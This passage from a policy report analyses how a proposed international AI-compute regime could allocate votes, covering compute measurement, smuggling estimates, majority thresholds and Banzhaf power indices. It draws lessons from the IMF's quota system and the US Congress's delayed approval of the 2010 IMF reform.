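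In a simplified example, the choice of weights determines which country has the most votes. Suppose that Taiwan fabricates all leading AI chips and that votes depend half on fabrication and half on compute by location. Taiwan would have 50 percent of the votes and the United States 36 percent. If fabrication counted for a quarter and location for three-quarters, the United States would have 54 percent and Taiwan 25 percent. There is no technical reason to prefer either set of weights, so each side could choose the one that suited it.

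The IMF's exponent of 0.95 would do little to reduce this concentration. Counted by location, the United States has about 7.2 times as much compute as China, and the exponent would lower that ratio only to about 6.5. Reducing it to two to one would take an exponent of about 0.35. An exponent that low would leave the formula with little connection to the quantity it was supposed to measure, and members might as well negotiate the shares directly.

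### Which country gets the credit

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between the country where a company has its headquarters and the country where production takes place. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine of the positions the report identifies in the AI supply chain, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov point out that neither connection by itself gives a government control. A voting rule would have to credit either the headquarters country or the production country, or divide the credit between them.

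The most advanced chips would be credited mainly to Taiwan whether a regime counted by headquarters or by place of production, but Taiwan's political status creates a different difficulty. The trade database behind World Trade Atlas puts Taiwan's exports in a category called "Other Asia, nes" (not elsewhere specified), which led the world in exports of integrated circuits in 2024. A regime that relied on these statistics would have its largest chip exporter listed under this category rather than as a country.

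Giving Taiwan its own votes might keep China out of the regime. But if the regime treated Taiwan as part of China, Beijing would receive nearly all the votes awarded for fabrication without controlling the factories that earned them. Taiwan's government would have little reason to supply production data or carry out the regime's decisions. If the regime didn't count Taiwan's output at all, the measure would miss almost everything it was meant to capture. A compromise over Taiwan's name, like the one at the Asian Development Bank, would be harder to reach for a member with most of the votes.

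Counting design, compute or money instead of chip fabrication would make Taiwan's status less urgent, because Taiwan would no longer be the largest member. It would also give little or no credit for fabrication, which every leading AI company depends on.

### Payments and market positions

A new IMF member pays up to 25 percent of its quota in SDRs or widely accepted currencies and the rest in its own currency (Beijing Review, 2010). Chip production, by contrast, is a market position, and a state doesn't give the regime anything by holding it. If TSMC doubled its output, Taiwan would have a stronger claim to votes, but the regime would have no more chips than before.

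An IMF member that exaggerates its economy to get more votes may have to pay for a larger quota. If a compute regime gave votes for industrial strength, suppliers could claim more strength without paying anything, so every supplier would have reason to choose the most flattering figures.

The designers could restore the connection by giving votes only for capacity that members hand over. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on the Nvidia H100 chip. If each country set aside 5 percent of the compute on its territory, the United States would contribute roughly 600,000 H100-equivalents and China about 85,000. The regime could lend this capacity to members without their own, much as the IMF lends currency.

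If every member contributed at the same rate, vote shares would be the same as before, but members would now have to contribute compute to get them. Governments would first have to obtain that compute. Five American companies own 71 percent of the world's compute, according to Epoch AI, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. The US government would need to buy capacity from them, tax them or require them to provide it, probably through legislation.

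Money would be the simplest contribution to verify, and states without a chip industry could provide it. But if members could pay as much as they liked, wealthy governments could buy votes, which is also a concern with voluntary contributions at the IMF. Limiting each member's payment would bring back the question of how to set the limit.

### Measuring and gaming the totals

Sastry and colleagues describe computing power as easy to measure, report and verify, which is true when an inspector has the chip at hand. National totals are harder because owners, users and data centres are often in different countries.

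Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore, bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. The company installed servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. A count by owner would credit these chips to Singapore, a count by location to the host countries, and a count by user to China.

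When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. An international inspectorate might also struggle to locate chips, since even the manufacturer initially had trouble.

Existing estimates handle these cases in ways that suit research better than voting. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns ownership without strict legal criteria and credits rented chips to the cloud company, so it counts OpenAI and Anthropic as owning little of the compute they use. Counting by location can also miss who uses the compute, because customers can use a data centre from anywhere. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that a system's location does not necessarily determine who uses it.

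The choice of unit can change the shares as much as the choice between location and ownership. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10 percent of their computing power, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data. China has relied more on weaker chips, partly because of export controls.

H100-equivalents measure a chip by its peak arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H20, designed for sale to China, has only about 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed but unusually fast memory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, or 224,000 H100-equivalents, and argues that the chip may be better than an H100 at running trained models. China would have good reason to demand a unit that counted memory, just as India has reason to prefer PPP.

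Smuggling makes China's total even less certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing as lower bounds because so much of the infrastructure is hidden. Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total. Combining that range with Stanford HAI's world total gives China about 9 to 17 percent of the world's compute, so the choice of smuggling estimate alone could nearly double China's vote.

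The estimate is careful given the evidence. Epoch AI calculated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, from reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and from evidence of resale inside China, and the results largely overlapped. Official statistics are not enough to settle the number. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

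Published totals can differ even for the United States. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* credits the country with 39.7 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what Stanford HAI reports for the whole world. A company's ranking is a weaker source than Stanford HAI's report, but a government seeking a larger vote could cite the ranking.

Voting by compute would also change what governments want to reveal. Today, a state that obtains restricted chips has reason to hide them. If chips brought votes, it would want to declare them, although China would have to admit possessing smuggled chips to claim votes for them. If the regime also limited compute, a state might declare enough chips to secure its votes and hide the rest.

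States could inflate their totals without lying by keeping obsolete chips plugged in, buying chips and leaving them idle, or persuading companies to move ownership to a local subsidiary. States would also dispute whether stored chips count. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China. A rule based on installed compute would exclude them, while a rule based on ownership would require proof of who owned them.

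Inspectors could check some of these claims with location verification, a group of methods for determining where a chip is. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes growing interest among American policymakers in using it to detect smuggling. Location verification would help with a count by territory, but it would not show who was renting the chip or whether the chip's work was useful.

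Even accurate figures would age quickly. In September 2025, the IMF updated its quota data with figures that ended in 2023 (IMF 2025), a tolerable delay for GDP. But the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. At that rate, the stock from two years earlier would equal only about 9 percent of the current total, so a compute regime with the IMF's delay would allocate votes based on a small, outdated part of the hardware it governed. More frequent counts would solve that problem, but members would have to accept new vote shares every year or even every few months.

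## Setting vote shares and majority thresholds

How much power a share of the votes gives a member depends on how many votes a decision needs. The founders of a compute regime would have to set majority thresholds as well as vote shares, and the thresholds could matter more.

### What each majority decides

Most IMF decisions, including the approval of individual loans, need only a simple majority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025). The treaty sets higher thresholds for some subjects, and the IMF (2016) lists those that apply to its financial decisions. These thresholds are shares of all votes, not only those cast, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no.

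| Majority | Examples | Votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Approving a loan; daily business | Half of the votes cast |
| 70% | Setting interest rates on loans and SDRs; postponing a repayment; suspending a member's voting rights | More than 30% |
| 85% | Changing quotas; allocating SDRs; selling gold; expelling a member; amending the treaty | More than 15% |

Roughly speaking, adjusting how the IMF operates requires a 70 percent majority, and changing its structure requires 85 percent. For instance, the IMF can change its method of valuing the SDR with a 70 percent majority, but needs 85 percent to change the principle behind the method. An amendment to the treaty also needs the acceptance of three-fifths of the members, whatever their size.

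The United States, with 16.49 percent of the votes, can block a decision that requires 85 percent, because the other 190 members have only 83.51 percent. No other member can do so alone. Japan, Germany and France could block one together, with 15.48 percent. Brazil, China, India and Russia have 13.52 percent and would need a partner such as Mexico. To block a decision that requires 70 percent, the United States would need partners with about another 13.5 percent.

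### How 80 percent became 85

The original treaty, in the U.S. Statutes at Large, required only four-fifths of the total vote for a change in quotas. Leech (2002), in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund*, recounts the argument behind that figure. The United States, which then had about 33 percent of the votes, wanted the power to block major decisions alone. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, preferred simple majorities. In 1943 he told the House of Lords that the American plan might involve "a somewhat greater surrender of national sovereignty" than the British one, because small groups could block changes that the United States wanted. For example, gold-producing countries might stop it from raising the gold value of the dollar.

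Members raised the threshold to 85 percent in 1969. According to Leech, this allowed the United States to reduce its financial contribution while keeping its veto. The change also helped any group of countries with between 15 and 20 percent of the votes. Treaty amendments still needed only 80 percent of the vote in the mid-1970s, when members were considering the second amendment, but they now need 85 percent too.

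The World Bank also raised its threshold for amendments. Its main lending arm originally required four-fifths of the votes, and the World Bank's *IBRD Articles of Agreement* now require 85 percent, again with three-fifths of the members. A 1992 law, in Justia's *2015 US Code* (2015), authorised the American governor to accept the same increase at the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies. The United States now has about 16 percent of the votes at the main lending arm and, according to the World Bank's *United States* (2026), 16.96 percent at the Corporation. If the threshold were still four-fifths, it could not block an amendment alone at either institution.

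According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States chose to let its vote share at the IMF decline to make room for new members and reduce its financial commitment, while protecting its veto over major decisions. Its share has fallen by about half since the 1940s, but it has never lost its veto, so the decline overstates its loss of power. A supplier in a compute regime might likewise accept a smaller share of the votes in return for a higher threshold that preserves its veto.

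### Why weights matter when nobody votes

Formal votes are rare at the IMF. Leech writes that the Executive Board avoids them because contested votes create confrontation, and that directors instead discuss a proposal until they reach consensus.

Voting weights still affect what members agree on. Everyone can work out how a vote would end, so the supporters of a proposal that would fail have to change it or drop it. The United States can therefore use its veto without casting a vote, and a count of formal vetoes would miss most of the veto's effect. Leech compares the IMF to a company whose largest shareholders rarely vote at the annual meeting but still have the attention of its managers.

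American influence also extends to decisions that the United States cannot block. Several studies that the Congressional Research Service cites suggest that US allies tend to get better terms from international lenders, even though an IMF loan needs only a simple majority. Voting rules cannot fully explain that. The United States also has diplomatic and financial means of persuading other members. A supplier of scarce chips would likewise have ways to influence importing states outside the regime's meetings.

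A compute regime meant to work by consensus would still need a voting rule, because the rule determines what happens if the talks fail. Members that would lose a vote have to offer concessions during the talks, because those that would win can wait for the vote.

### Measuring power with the Banzhaf index

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF* (Kurz, 2016) gives the example of a committee whose three members have 49, 49 and 2 percent of the votes. Any two of them make a majority and none can pass anything alone, so all three have equal power. A member can also have a vote but no power. From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg's vote in the council of the European Economic Community could never change a result.

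The Banzhaf index measures this kind of power. A coalition is the set of members that vote for a proposal. A member is decisive in a coalition if the coalition has enough votes with that member and too few without it. The index is the member's share of all the decisive positions:

Banzhaf index = member's decisive positions ÷ decisive positions of all members

Suppose a compute regime has five members with 100 votes between them. A has 40 votes, B 20, C 15, D 15 and E 10. A, B and C are supplier states, and D and E are importing states. Each can vote yes or no, so there are 32 possible coalitions, counting the one in which nobody votes yes.

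If a decision needs more than 50 votes, A and B can pass it together with 60. Both are decisive, because neither could pass it without the other. If C joins them, only A is decisive, since A and C have 55 votes without B. E is decisive only when B, C, D and E vote together against A. They have 60 votes, and without E they would have 50, one too few.

Counting every coalition in this way gives A 13 decisive positions, B, C and D three each, and E one, for a total of 23. A therefore has 57 percent of the power with 40 percent of the votes. B has the same power as C, despite having five more votes.

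| Threshold | Coalitions that can act | A (%) | B (%) | C (%) | D (%) | E (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 votes | 15 of 32 | 57 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 4 |
| At least 70 votes | 9 of 32 | 43 | 24 | 14 | 14 | 5 |
| At least 85 votes | 4 of 32 | 29 | 29 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

Raising the threshold makes power more equal but makes it harder for the regime to pass decisions. At 85 votes, a decision needs the support of all five members or any four that include both A and B. A and B therefore each have a veto. C, D and E do not, but any two of them can block a decision together.

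### What a high threshold protects

At the 85-vote threshold, the two importing states can block a new rule that all three suppliers want. At either of the lower thresholds, the suppliers can pass it with their 75 votes. Small members therefore have good reason to ask for a high threshold on decisions that would impose new limits on them.

The same threshold also protects the existing weights. Suppose A's share of the chip industry falls by half while D's doubles, and the members propose to change the votes to match. They would vote on the proposal with the old weights, so A, the member with the most to lose, would still have 40 votes and could veto the change. D would then have no way to use its new strength inside the regime. The IMF is in a similar position, and the United States used its veto to delay the 2010 package.

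A high threshold favours the default, meaning whatever happens when members fail to agree. Without agreement, a new restriction does not take effect and the old voting weights stay in place. Export licences could have either default. If chips may be sold unless the regime objects, a high threshold makes it hard to cut E off. But if every sale needs the regime's approval, the same threshold lets A or B alone block sales to E. A designer who wants to protect importing states therefore has to settle the default before choosing the threshold.

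An IMF member can refuse a change in its own quota, but its share of the total can still fall if other members' quotas grow.

### What basic votes change

Basic votes are the usual concession to small members. Each IMF member originally had 250 basic votes. Because that number stayed the same while quotas grew, basic votes fell from over 14 percent of the total in 1956 to 2.1 percent in 1999, according to Leech. Their share stopped shrinking only when members adopted the present fixed percentage.

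In the invented regime, basic votes at about the IMF's level make little difference to the vote share of A, the largest member. Even if a quarter of all votes were divided equally among members, A would remain well ahead of the others.

| Basic votes (% of total) | A (%) | B (%) | C (%) | D (%) | E (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| 5.5 | 38.9 | 20 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 10.6 |
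| 25 | 35 | 20 | 16.3 | 16.3 | 12.5 |

E gains votes in both cases but loses all its power. B, C and D together now have just over half of the votes, so they no longer need E to outvote A. At the 85 percent threshold, C and D also gain vetoes because each now has more than 15 percent. Every decision then needs A, B, C and D, so E's vote cannot affect the result. Under the simple majority, E's vote could affect the result again only if basic votes made up at least a third of the total.

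The example is sensitive because B, C and D start with exactly half of the votes. But similar effects occur in real organisations, and game theorists call them the paradox of redistribution. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) cites a 1980 study by Jacob Dreyer and Andrew Schotter, which found that 38 countries would gain power from an IMF reform that reduced their share of the votes. Small states that negotiate for basic votes should therefore calculate what those votes would let them do at every threshold the regime plans to use.

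Basic votes can determine whether a large member close to a threshold falls above or below it. If votes followed the location of compute, for example, basic votes of 5.5 percent would lower the American share from 72 to about 68 percent, and the United States would then need a partner for decisions that require a 70 percent majority. Larger basic votes can also have awkward side effects. Colodenco and colleagues find that raising basic votes alone at the IMF would help the vast majority of developing countries but reduce China's share.

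### Studies of power at the IMF

Several researchers have calculated Banzhaf indices for the IMF's Board of Governors. Their results for the United States are similar, although they used votes from different years.

| Study | Year of data | US votes (%) | US power at 50% (%) | US power at 85% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leech | 1999 | 17.55 | 25.40 | 3.57 |
| Kurz | 2015 | 16.74 | 24.26 | 2.85 |
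| Petróczy | After the 2010 reform | 16.49 | 23.26 | 2.90 |

For simple-majority decisions, the United States' share of voting power is about 40 percent larger than its share of votes, while the other large members have slightly less power than their vote shares. Petróczy gives Japan 5.54 percent of the power for 6.14 percent of the votes, and China 5.49 percent for 6.08 percent. For decisions that require an 85 percent majority, the United States, Japan, China and Germany each have 2.90 percent of the power.

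Leech also measured how easily the Board could act. At a simple majority, half of all possible coalitions can pass a decision. The proportion falls to 22 percent at a threshold of 60 percent, 3 percent at 70, and about one in 80,000 at 85. Leech used two measures from the sociologist James Coleman to separate the power to block decisions from the power to get them passed. At a simple majority, the United States could turn 76 percent of winning coalitions into losing ones by leaving, and the same percentage of losing coalitions into winning ones by joining. At a 60 percent threshold, it could defeat 98 percent of winning coalitions by leaving, but could turn only 28 percent of losing ones into winning ones by joining. At 85 percent, it can block any decision but has almost no power to get one passed, much as Keynes warned.

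Leech concluded that the IMF should make all its decisions by simple majority and that the United States would gain influence if it did. That conclusion depends on what the United States wants from the IMF. A government that mostly wants to prevent changes would reasonably prefer the veto. In a compute regime, a supplier that already controlled its own exports might also prefer a veto, while one that wanted the regime to limit its rivals would find a lower threshold more useful.

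Leech also proposed choosing the weights to produce the intended power, instead of assuming that a member's share of the votes equals its share of the power. To give the United States 17.55 percent of the power in 1999, the IMF would have had to give it about 14 percent of the votes for simple-majority decisions but nearly 70 percent for decisions that needed an 85 percent majority, so no single set of weights would have worked for both.

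Petróczy kept the weights and found that power matched them most closely at a threshold of 58 or 59 percent, depending on how one measures the difference. At 58 percent, the United States would have 16.93 percent of the power, and about 26 percent of coalitions could act. In principle, changing the threshold would be easier than changing the weights, because members would not have to agree on whose share should shrink. But the United States would lose its veto, and it can block the amendment needed to change the treaty's thresholds.

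### The assumption behind the index

The Banzhaf index gives every coalition equal weight, as if each member voted by tossing a coin, but governments do not vote that way. Reynaud, Thimann and Gatarek (2007), in *Proximity and Linkages among Coalition Participants*, object that the index treats voters as symmetric, and apply an alternative measure to the IMF. The political scientists George Tsebelis and Geoffrey Garrett criticized the use of such indices for the European Union more harshly, arguing that an index that ignores preferences cannot explain how governments behave. Leech replies that the indices are meant for designing institutions, not predicting votes. A constitution has to work for decades, and its drafters cannot know who will be allied with whom.

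That is a fair defence of using the index to compare rules, but it is weaker when the results concern an organisation's ability to act. Nine of the IMF's sixteen completed quota reviews ended in an increase. If only one coalition in 80,000 could pass an 85 percent decision, a literal reading would suggest that almost none did. Governments negotiate until they have enough support, so they reach large majorities far more often than chance would allow.

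The equal scores for the United States and Japan at 85 percent are misleading for the same reason. Randomly chosen coalitions that reach 85 percent usually do so with few votes to spare, so losing Japan would put nearly all of them below the threshold. In real negotiations, however, a proposal might have the support of all members but one, and the United States could then block it alone while Japan could not.

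Different indices can give very different results. The Shapley–Shubik index considers every order in which members could join a coalition one at a time, and measures the share of those orders in which a given member's votes bring the coalition to the threshold. Using this index, Kurz calculates that the United States has 18.9 percent of the power at an 85 percent threshold and Japan has 6.5 percent, while the Banzhaf index gives each 2.9 percent. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) uses another index and finds that only 77 of 188 members have any power.

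Leech and Petróczy both prefer the Banzhaf index for bodies with one large member and many small ones. Leech had found earlier that it fitted independent evidence about company shareholders better than the Shapley–Shubik index did. But Petróczy also shows that its results can be extreme. If one member has 20 percent of the votes and 300 equal members share the rest, the Banzhaf index gives the large member 99.89 percent of the power under a simple majority, while the Shapley–Shubik index gives it about 25 percent. The Banzhaf figure is so high because the small members' votes nearly cancel out when each decides at random, so the large member settles almost every question. The result would change completely if even a third of the small members voted together.

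Alliances matter just as much at the IMF. Petróczy cites Jonathan Strand and David Rapkin, who found that a united European bloc could rival or surpass American influence. A team led by Fuad Aleskerov accounted for which countries were likely to cooperate and found that, at high majority thresholds, the group of countries represented by the Netherlands had more power than the United States.

The index gives the importers D and E four of the 23 decisive positions under a simple majority, or about 17 percent of the power. But suppliers and importers in a compute regime might often vote as blocs. If A, B and C always vote together, their 75 votes are enough to pass a measure even at a threshold of 70, and the importers have no power. At a threshold of 85, the suppliers also need either D or E. The importers can block them only if both refuse, so the suppliers could offer chips to whichever one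 asked for less.

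## Getting new shares approved: the 2010 IMF reform in the US Congress

On 15 December 2010, the IMF's governors voted to double quotas and shift votes towards large emerging economies. *How to reform the IMF now*, by Paulo Nogueira Batista and Torres, who had both served on the IMF's Executive Board, says that the United States supported the package and that it received more than 95 percent of the votes. But the US government needed an act of Congress to formally accept the package, and Congress did not pass one until December 2015.

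### What the members agreed

The package raised total quotas from SDR 238.4 billion to SDR 476.8 billion, according to the IMF (2010). Much of the increase would replace money that members had already committed. They had lent the IMF large sums during the financial crisis through the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB), and the IMF would reduce those credit lines as quotas grew.

Under the reform, members would also elect every director on the Executive Board. Until then, the five members with the largest quotas had appointed their own directors, while the rest held elections. The advanced European economies promised to give up two of their seats. The governors also asked for a review of the quota formula by January 2013 and brought forward the next general review of quotas, the fifteenth, to January 2014.

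The IMF advertised a shift of more than 6 percent of quota shares to "dynamic" emerging and developing economies. These included all the under-represented ones, plus some others that were growing in importance and were not heavily over-represented. Emerging and developing economies as a whole would gain only 2.8 percentage points of quotas and 2.6 points of votes, according to the IMF's *Illustration of Proposed Quota and Voting Shares* (2010), because more than half of the shift came from other emerging and developing economies. Saudi Arabia's vote share, for example, would fall from 2.80 to 2.01 percent, and Venezuela's from 1.08 to 0.77 percent.

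| Member | Vote share before (%) | Vote share after (%) | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.73 | 16.48 | −0.2 |
| China | 3.81 | 6.07 | +2.3 |
| India | 2.34 | 2.63 | +0.3 |
| Brazil | 1.71 | 2.22 | +0.5 |
| Germany | 5.80 | 5.31 | −0.5 |
| Belgium | 1.86 | 1.30 | −0.6 |

The "before" figures include a smaller reform from 2008, which took effect in March 2011. China's gain would be nearly as large as the net gain of all emerging and developing economies together. Belgium would lose 30 percent of its votes. The United States would lose a quarter of a percentage point but keep its veto.

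### Why the quotas had to wait for the amendment

Electing every director required an amendment to the IMF's treaty, which three-fifths of the members (113 of 188), with 85 percent of the votes, had to accept. The quota increases needed only the consent of members with 70 percent of quotas. But the IMF's *Fifteenth General Review of Quotas* explains that the governors had also decided that no quota increase could take effect until the amendment did. The amendment therefore let the United States block the quota increases too, even though it made little practical difference to American representation. The United States would elect its director with its own votes instead of appointing one.

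Batista and Torres argue that the link was unnecessary because the two reforms were independent and had different approval procedures. But the link protected the United States. Without it, the other members could have met the 70 percent test and begun paying for their increases while Congress was still deciding. If all of them had doubled their quotas as planned and the United States had not, the American vote share would have fallen to about 9 percent, far too little for a veto.

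According to the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms*, Congress had to pass a law before the administration could accept a treaty amendment or consent to a new quota. Congress would probably also have to appropriate money, although the total American commitment would stay the same. For nearly three decades, the government had budgeted payments to the IMF as an exchange of assets with no net cost. In 2009 it began to treat new commitments as lines of credit and set money aside for possible losses. The Congressional Budget Office put that reserve at $5 billion for about $108 billion of commitments. The transfer would therefore have to compete with other items in a spending bill, even though it cost almost nothing.

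### The first requests

IMF members had promised to make their best efforts to finish the reform by the IMF's annual meetings in 2012, according to the IMF's *2010 Reforms and Fifteenth General Review of Quotas* (2015). That date passed before the Obama administration had made a formal budget request. The administration had looked for support in Congress, but members of both chambers had introduced proposals to cancel the money that Congress committed to the IMF in 2009, partly because they objected to its use in the eurozone debt crisis. The administration then put off its request because of the 2012 presidential election, Wroughton and Lawder reported for Reuters in *U.S. Senate rebuffs Obama request to shift funds for IMF*.

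In March 2013 the Treasury tried to add the reform to a bill that would keep the government open after the end of the month. The Republican-controlled House refused. The administration hoped the Democratic-controlled Senate would include it, but the Senate bill's drafters also rejected it as too politically sensitive at a time of spending cuts. More than 130 academics and policy experts had written to congressional leaders in support of the reform.

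The Center for Global Development's *A Missed Opportunity for Sensible US Action on IMF* (2013) called the transfer routine and the American position embarrassing. The first formal budget request came that spring, for fiscal year 2014, and a House subcommittee held a hearing on it in April. The House Financial Services Committee's *Evaluating U.S. Contributions to the International Monetary Fund* (2013), written for the hearing, put the proposed increase in the American quota at about $63 billion. In *Written Testimony before the House Financial Services Sub-Committee* (2013), Brainard, the Treasury's witness, reminded the subcommittee that members of both parties in Congress had voted in 1945 to join the IMF.

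The request failed again in January 2014, when negotiators left it out of a $1.01 trillion spending bill. Harold Rogers, the Republican who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, told reporters that $63 billion was "no small matter" (Associated Press, *Administration fails in bid to win IMF funding*, 2014). By then, the Treasury had tried to attach the reform to several bills, and an Indian finance ministry official said India was "disappointed" (Reuters, carried by Lincoln Daily News, 2014).

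### The Ukraine aid bill

Russia's occupation of Crimea gave the administration another opportunity. On 6 March 2014, the House passed a Ukraine loan-guarantee bill that did not mention the IMF (Congressional Record, 2014). The Senate Foreign Relations Committee combined similar aid with the IMF reform. Supporters argued that the two belonged together because the IMF would lead any rescue of Ukraine's economy and a larger quota would let Ukraine borrow more.

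More than two dozen former senior officials, including Henry Kissinger and Condoleezza Rice, signed a letter supporting the reform. According to *U.S. Ukraine Aid Frustrated by IMF Reform Debate* (Lobe, 2014), the letter claimed that the reform would raise Ukraine's access to rapid IMF financing by 60 percent, from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. The IMF's quota figures imply an increase of just under 50 percent. Opponents could use the same figures to argue against the reform, since Russia's quota share would rise from 2.5 to 2.7 percent while Ukraine's would fall. Senator Marco Rubio complained that the reform would give "Putin's Russia something it wants". John Boehner, the Speaker of the House, said the IMF money had nothing to do with Ukraine.

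Some Republicans offered to support the IMF reform in exchange for a halt to an unrelated rule proposed by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. The rule would have limited electoral campaigning by tax-exempt groups that did not have to name their donors. Conservatives had far more money in such groups and wanted the rule stopped. Senator Bob Corker suggested that halting it might be what "pulls through the IMF piece", according to NPR's *What's Holding Up Ukraine Aid Bill In Congress?* (2014). Harry Reid, the Democratic leader in the Senate, refused to link the two, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Won’t let GOP link Ukraine aid, IRS rules, Reid says* (2014).

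On 25 March, Senate Democrats removed the IMF provisions so that the aid could pass. The Associated Press' *Dems remove hurdle to clear passage of Ukraine aid* reports that Reid thought most senators wanted to keep the provisions, but that a bill containing them would not pass the House. Christine Lagarde, the IMF's managing director, said she was "utterly disappointed" (IMF (2014)).

### What opponents objected to

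The Treasury's standard reply was that the reform required no new American money and preserved the American veto. The figures in the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* (2015) support the claim about money, with the American quota rising from $58.5 billion to $115.2 billion while the commitment to the NAB falls from $95.9 billion to $39.1 billion. The $56.7 billion transferred was less than the $63 billion of earlier debates because the SDR had lost value against the dollar.

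But the United States would have less control over the money once it moved to the quota. Before the IMF could lend NAB money, participants with 85 percent of the commitments had to activate the fund, for at most six months at a time, and the United States could block this. Lending quota money needed only a simple majority of the Executive Board. *Congress Should Not Lamely Duck a Fight over the IMF Reform Package*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, warned that the IMF could use the larger quotas for loans to countries it had reason to believe would not repay. The Congressional Research Service agreed that the transfer could reduce American control somewhat, but pointed out that the United States had never lost money on its quota.

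The dispute therefore involved two US vetoes, and the Treasury's reply covered only one. The United States would keep its veto over quotas and treaty amendments, so fear of losing that veto cannot explain the delay. But it would give up some of its power to block emergency lending, and fiscal conservatives had a coherent reason to object to that. They also argued that the IMF already had enough resources, since it had managed to borrow more whenever it needed to in a crisis.

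Some opponents also doubted that emerging economies shared the norms of the existing institutions, and feared that giving them a larger say would lead to policies that the advanced economies liked less. This objection comes closest to entrenchment. The American share would barely change, so they were trying to limit the influence of rising members. The objection probably made the reform less popular, but the reasons leaders gave for each refusal were mostly about money, Ukraine or the IRS.

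### Looking for a way around Congress

In October 2014, IMF members agreed to consider other options if the reform had not taken effect by the end of the year. Congress then left the reform out of the spending law for 2015. In January 2015, the Executive Board proposed that the governors express "deep regret" and ask for interim steps by 30 June (IMF (2015)). These steps were meant to advance the 2010 reform without replacing it.

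Batista and Torres proposed separating the quota increases from the amendment. The governors could do this with 85 percent of the votes, which would require the agreement of the US administration but not of Congress. Members that had consented could then pay for their new quotas. The US share might temporarily fall below 15 percent, so the governors would reassure the United States by promising not to consider any decision that required an 85 percent majority without its consent. Congress could restore the formal veto at any time by approving the American increase, and Batista and Torres thought this would encourage it to act.

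The Congressional Research Service considered this option highly unlikely, because no administration would want to give up the legal veto. A promise from the other governors would have been a political commitment, which they could later break. The Bretton Woods Project, a British group that monitors the IMF and the World Bank, reported in *Developing countries seek to bypass stalled IMF and World Bank reform* (2015) that the IMF did not include the idea in its policy papers on possible reforms.

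The alternative was to raise quotas only for the most under-represented members, as the IMF had done in its 2008 reform. These ad hoc increases would not change the American quota, so they would not need approval from Congress. They would reduce the American share, but total quotas could have grown by about 11 percent, or SDR 27 billion, before the American vote share fell to 15 percent. Bringing China alone up to the quota share agreed in 2010 would have taken only about SDR 6 billion. An ad hoc increase could have delivered much of the realignment, though not the doubling of quotas or the changes to the board.

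The Executive Board could not agree on an interim step by its June deadline, so it asked for more time and urged the United States to ratify the reform. If the United States had not done so by 15 September, the directors would choose an interim solution and complete the work by mid-December (IMF (2015)). In September, India's director, Rakesh Mohan, said that colleagues were becoming more open to ad hoc increases. Brazil's director, Otaviano Canuto, expected an ad hoc increase but said the board had not yet discussed the possibilities. Jacob Funk Kirkegaard, an economist at the Peterson Institute in Washington, read their public comments as a signal to Congress that other countries were ready to go ahead without the United States.

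One part of the package had already gone ahead because it required no legal approval. Belgium and the Netherlands merged their groups on the Executive Board in November 2012, which reduced the number of European seats. But regrouping did not change members' votes, and Belgium kept the larger vote share it had agreed to give up.

### The bargain of December 2015

In 2015 some Republicans began asking for changes to how the IMF lent money. Normally, it could make very large loans only to countries whose debts it judged sustainable. In 2010, to lend to Greece, it introduced a "systemic exemption" that allowed such loans despite doubts about repayment if refusing might spread the crisis to other countries. At a House Financial Services Committee hearing in June 2015, a member complained that a loan to Greece had reached 3,212 percent of Greece's quota. John Taylor, an economist who had helped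 design the lending rules as a Treasury official, told the committee to start by repealing the exemption (Taylor (2015)).

Kahn writes in *IMF Reform Moves Forward* that the idea of exchanging the exemption for quota reform also came from Taylor. Kahn, an economist at the Council on Foreign Relations, had supported the exemption but thought giving it up was a small concession. IMF staff had also come to favour removing it. Unlike the trade over the IRS, this one concerned the IMF itself and required something of the administration that many other members could accept.

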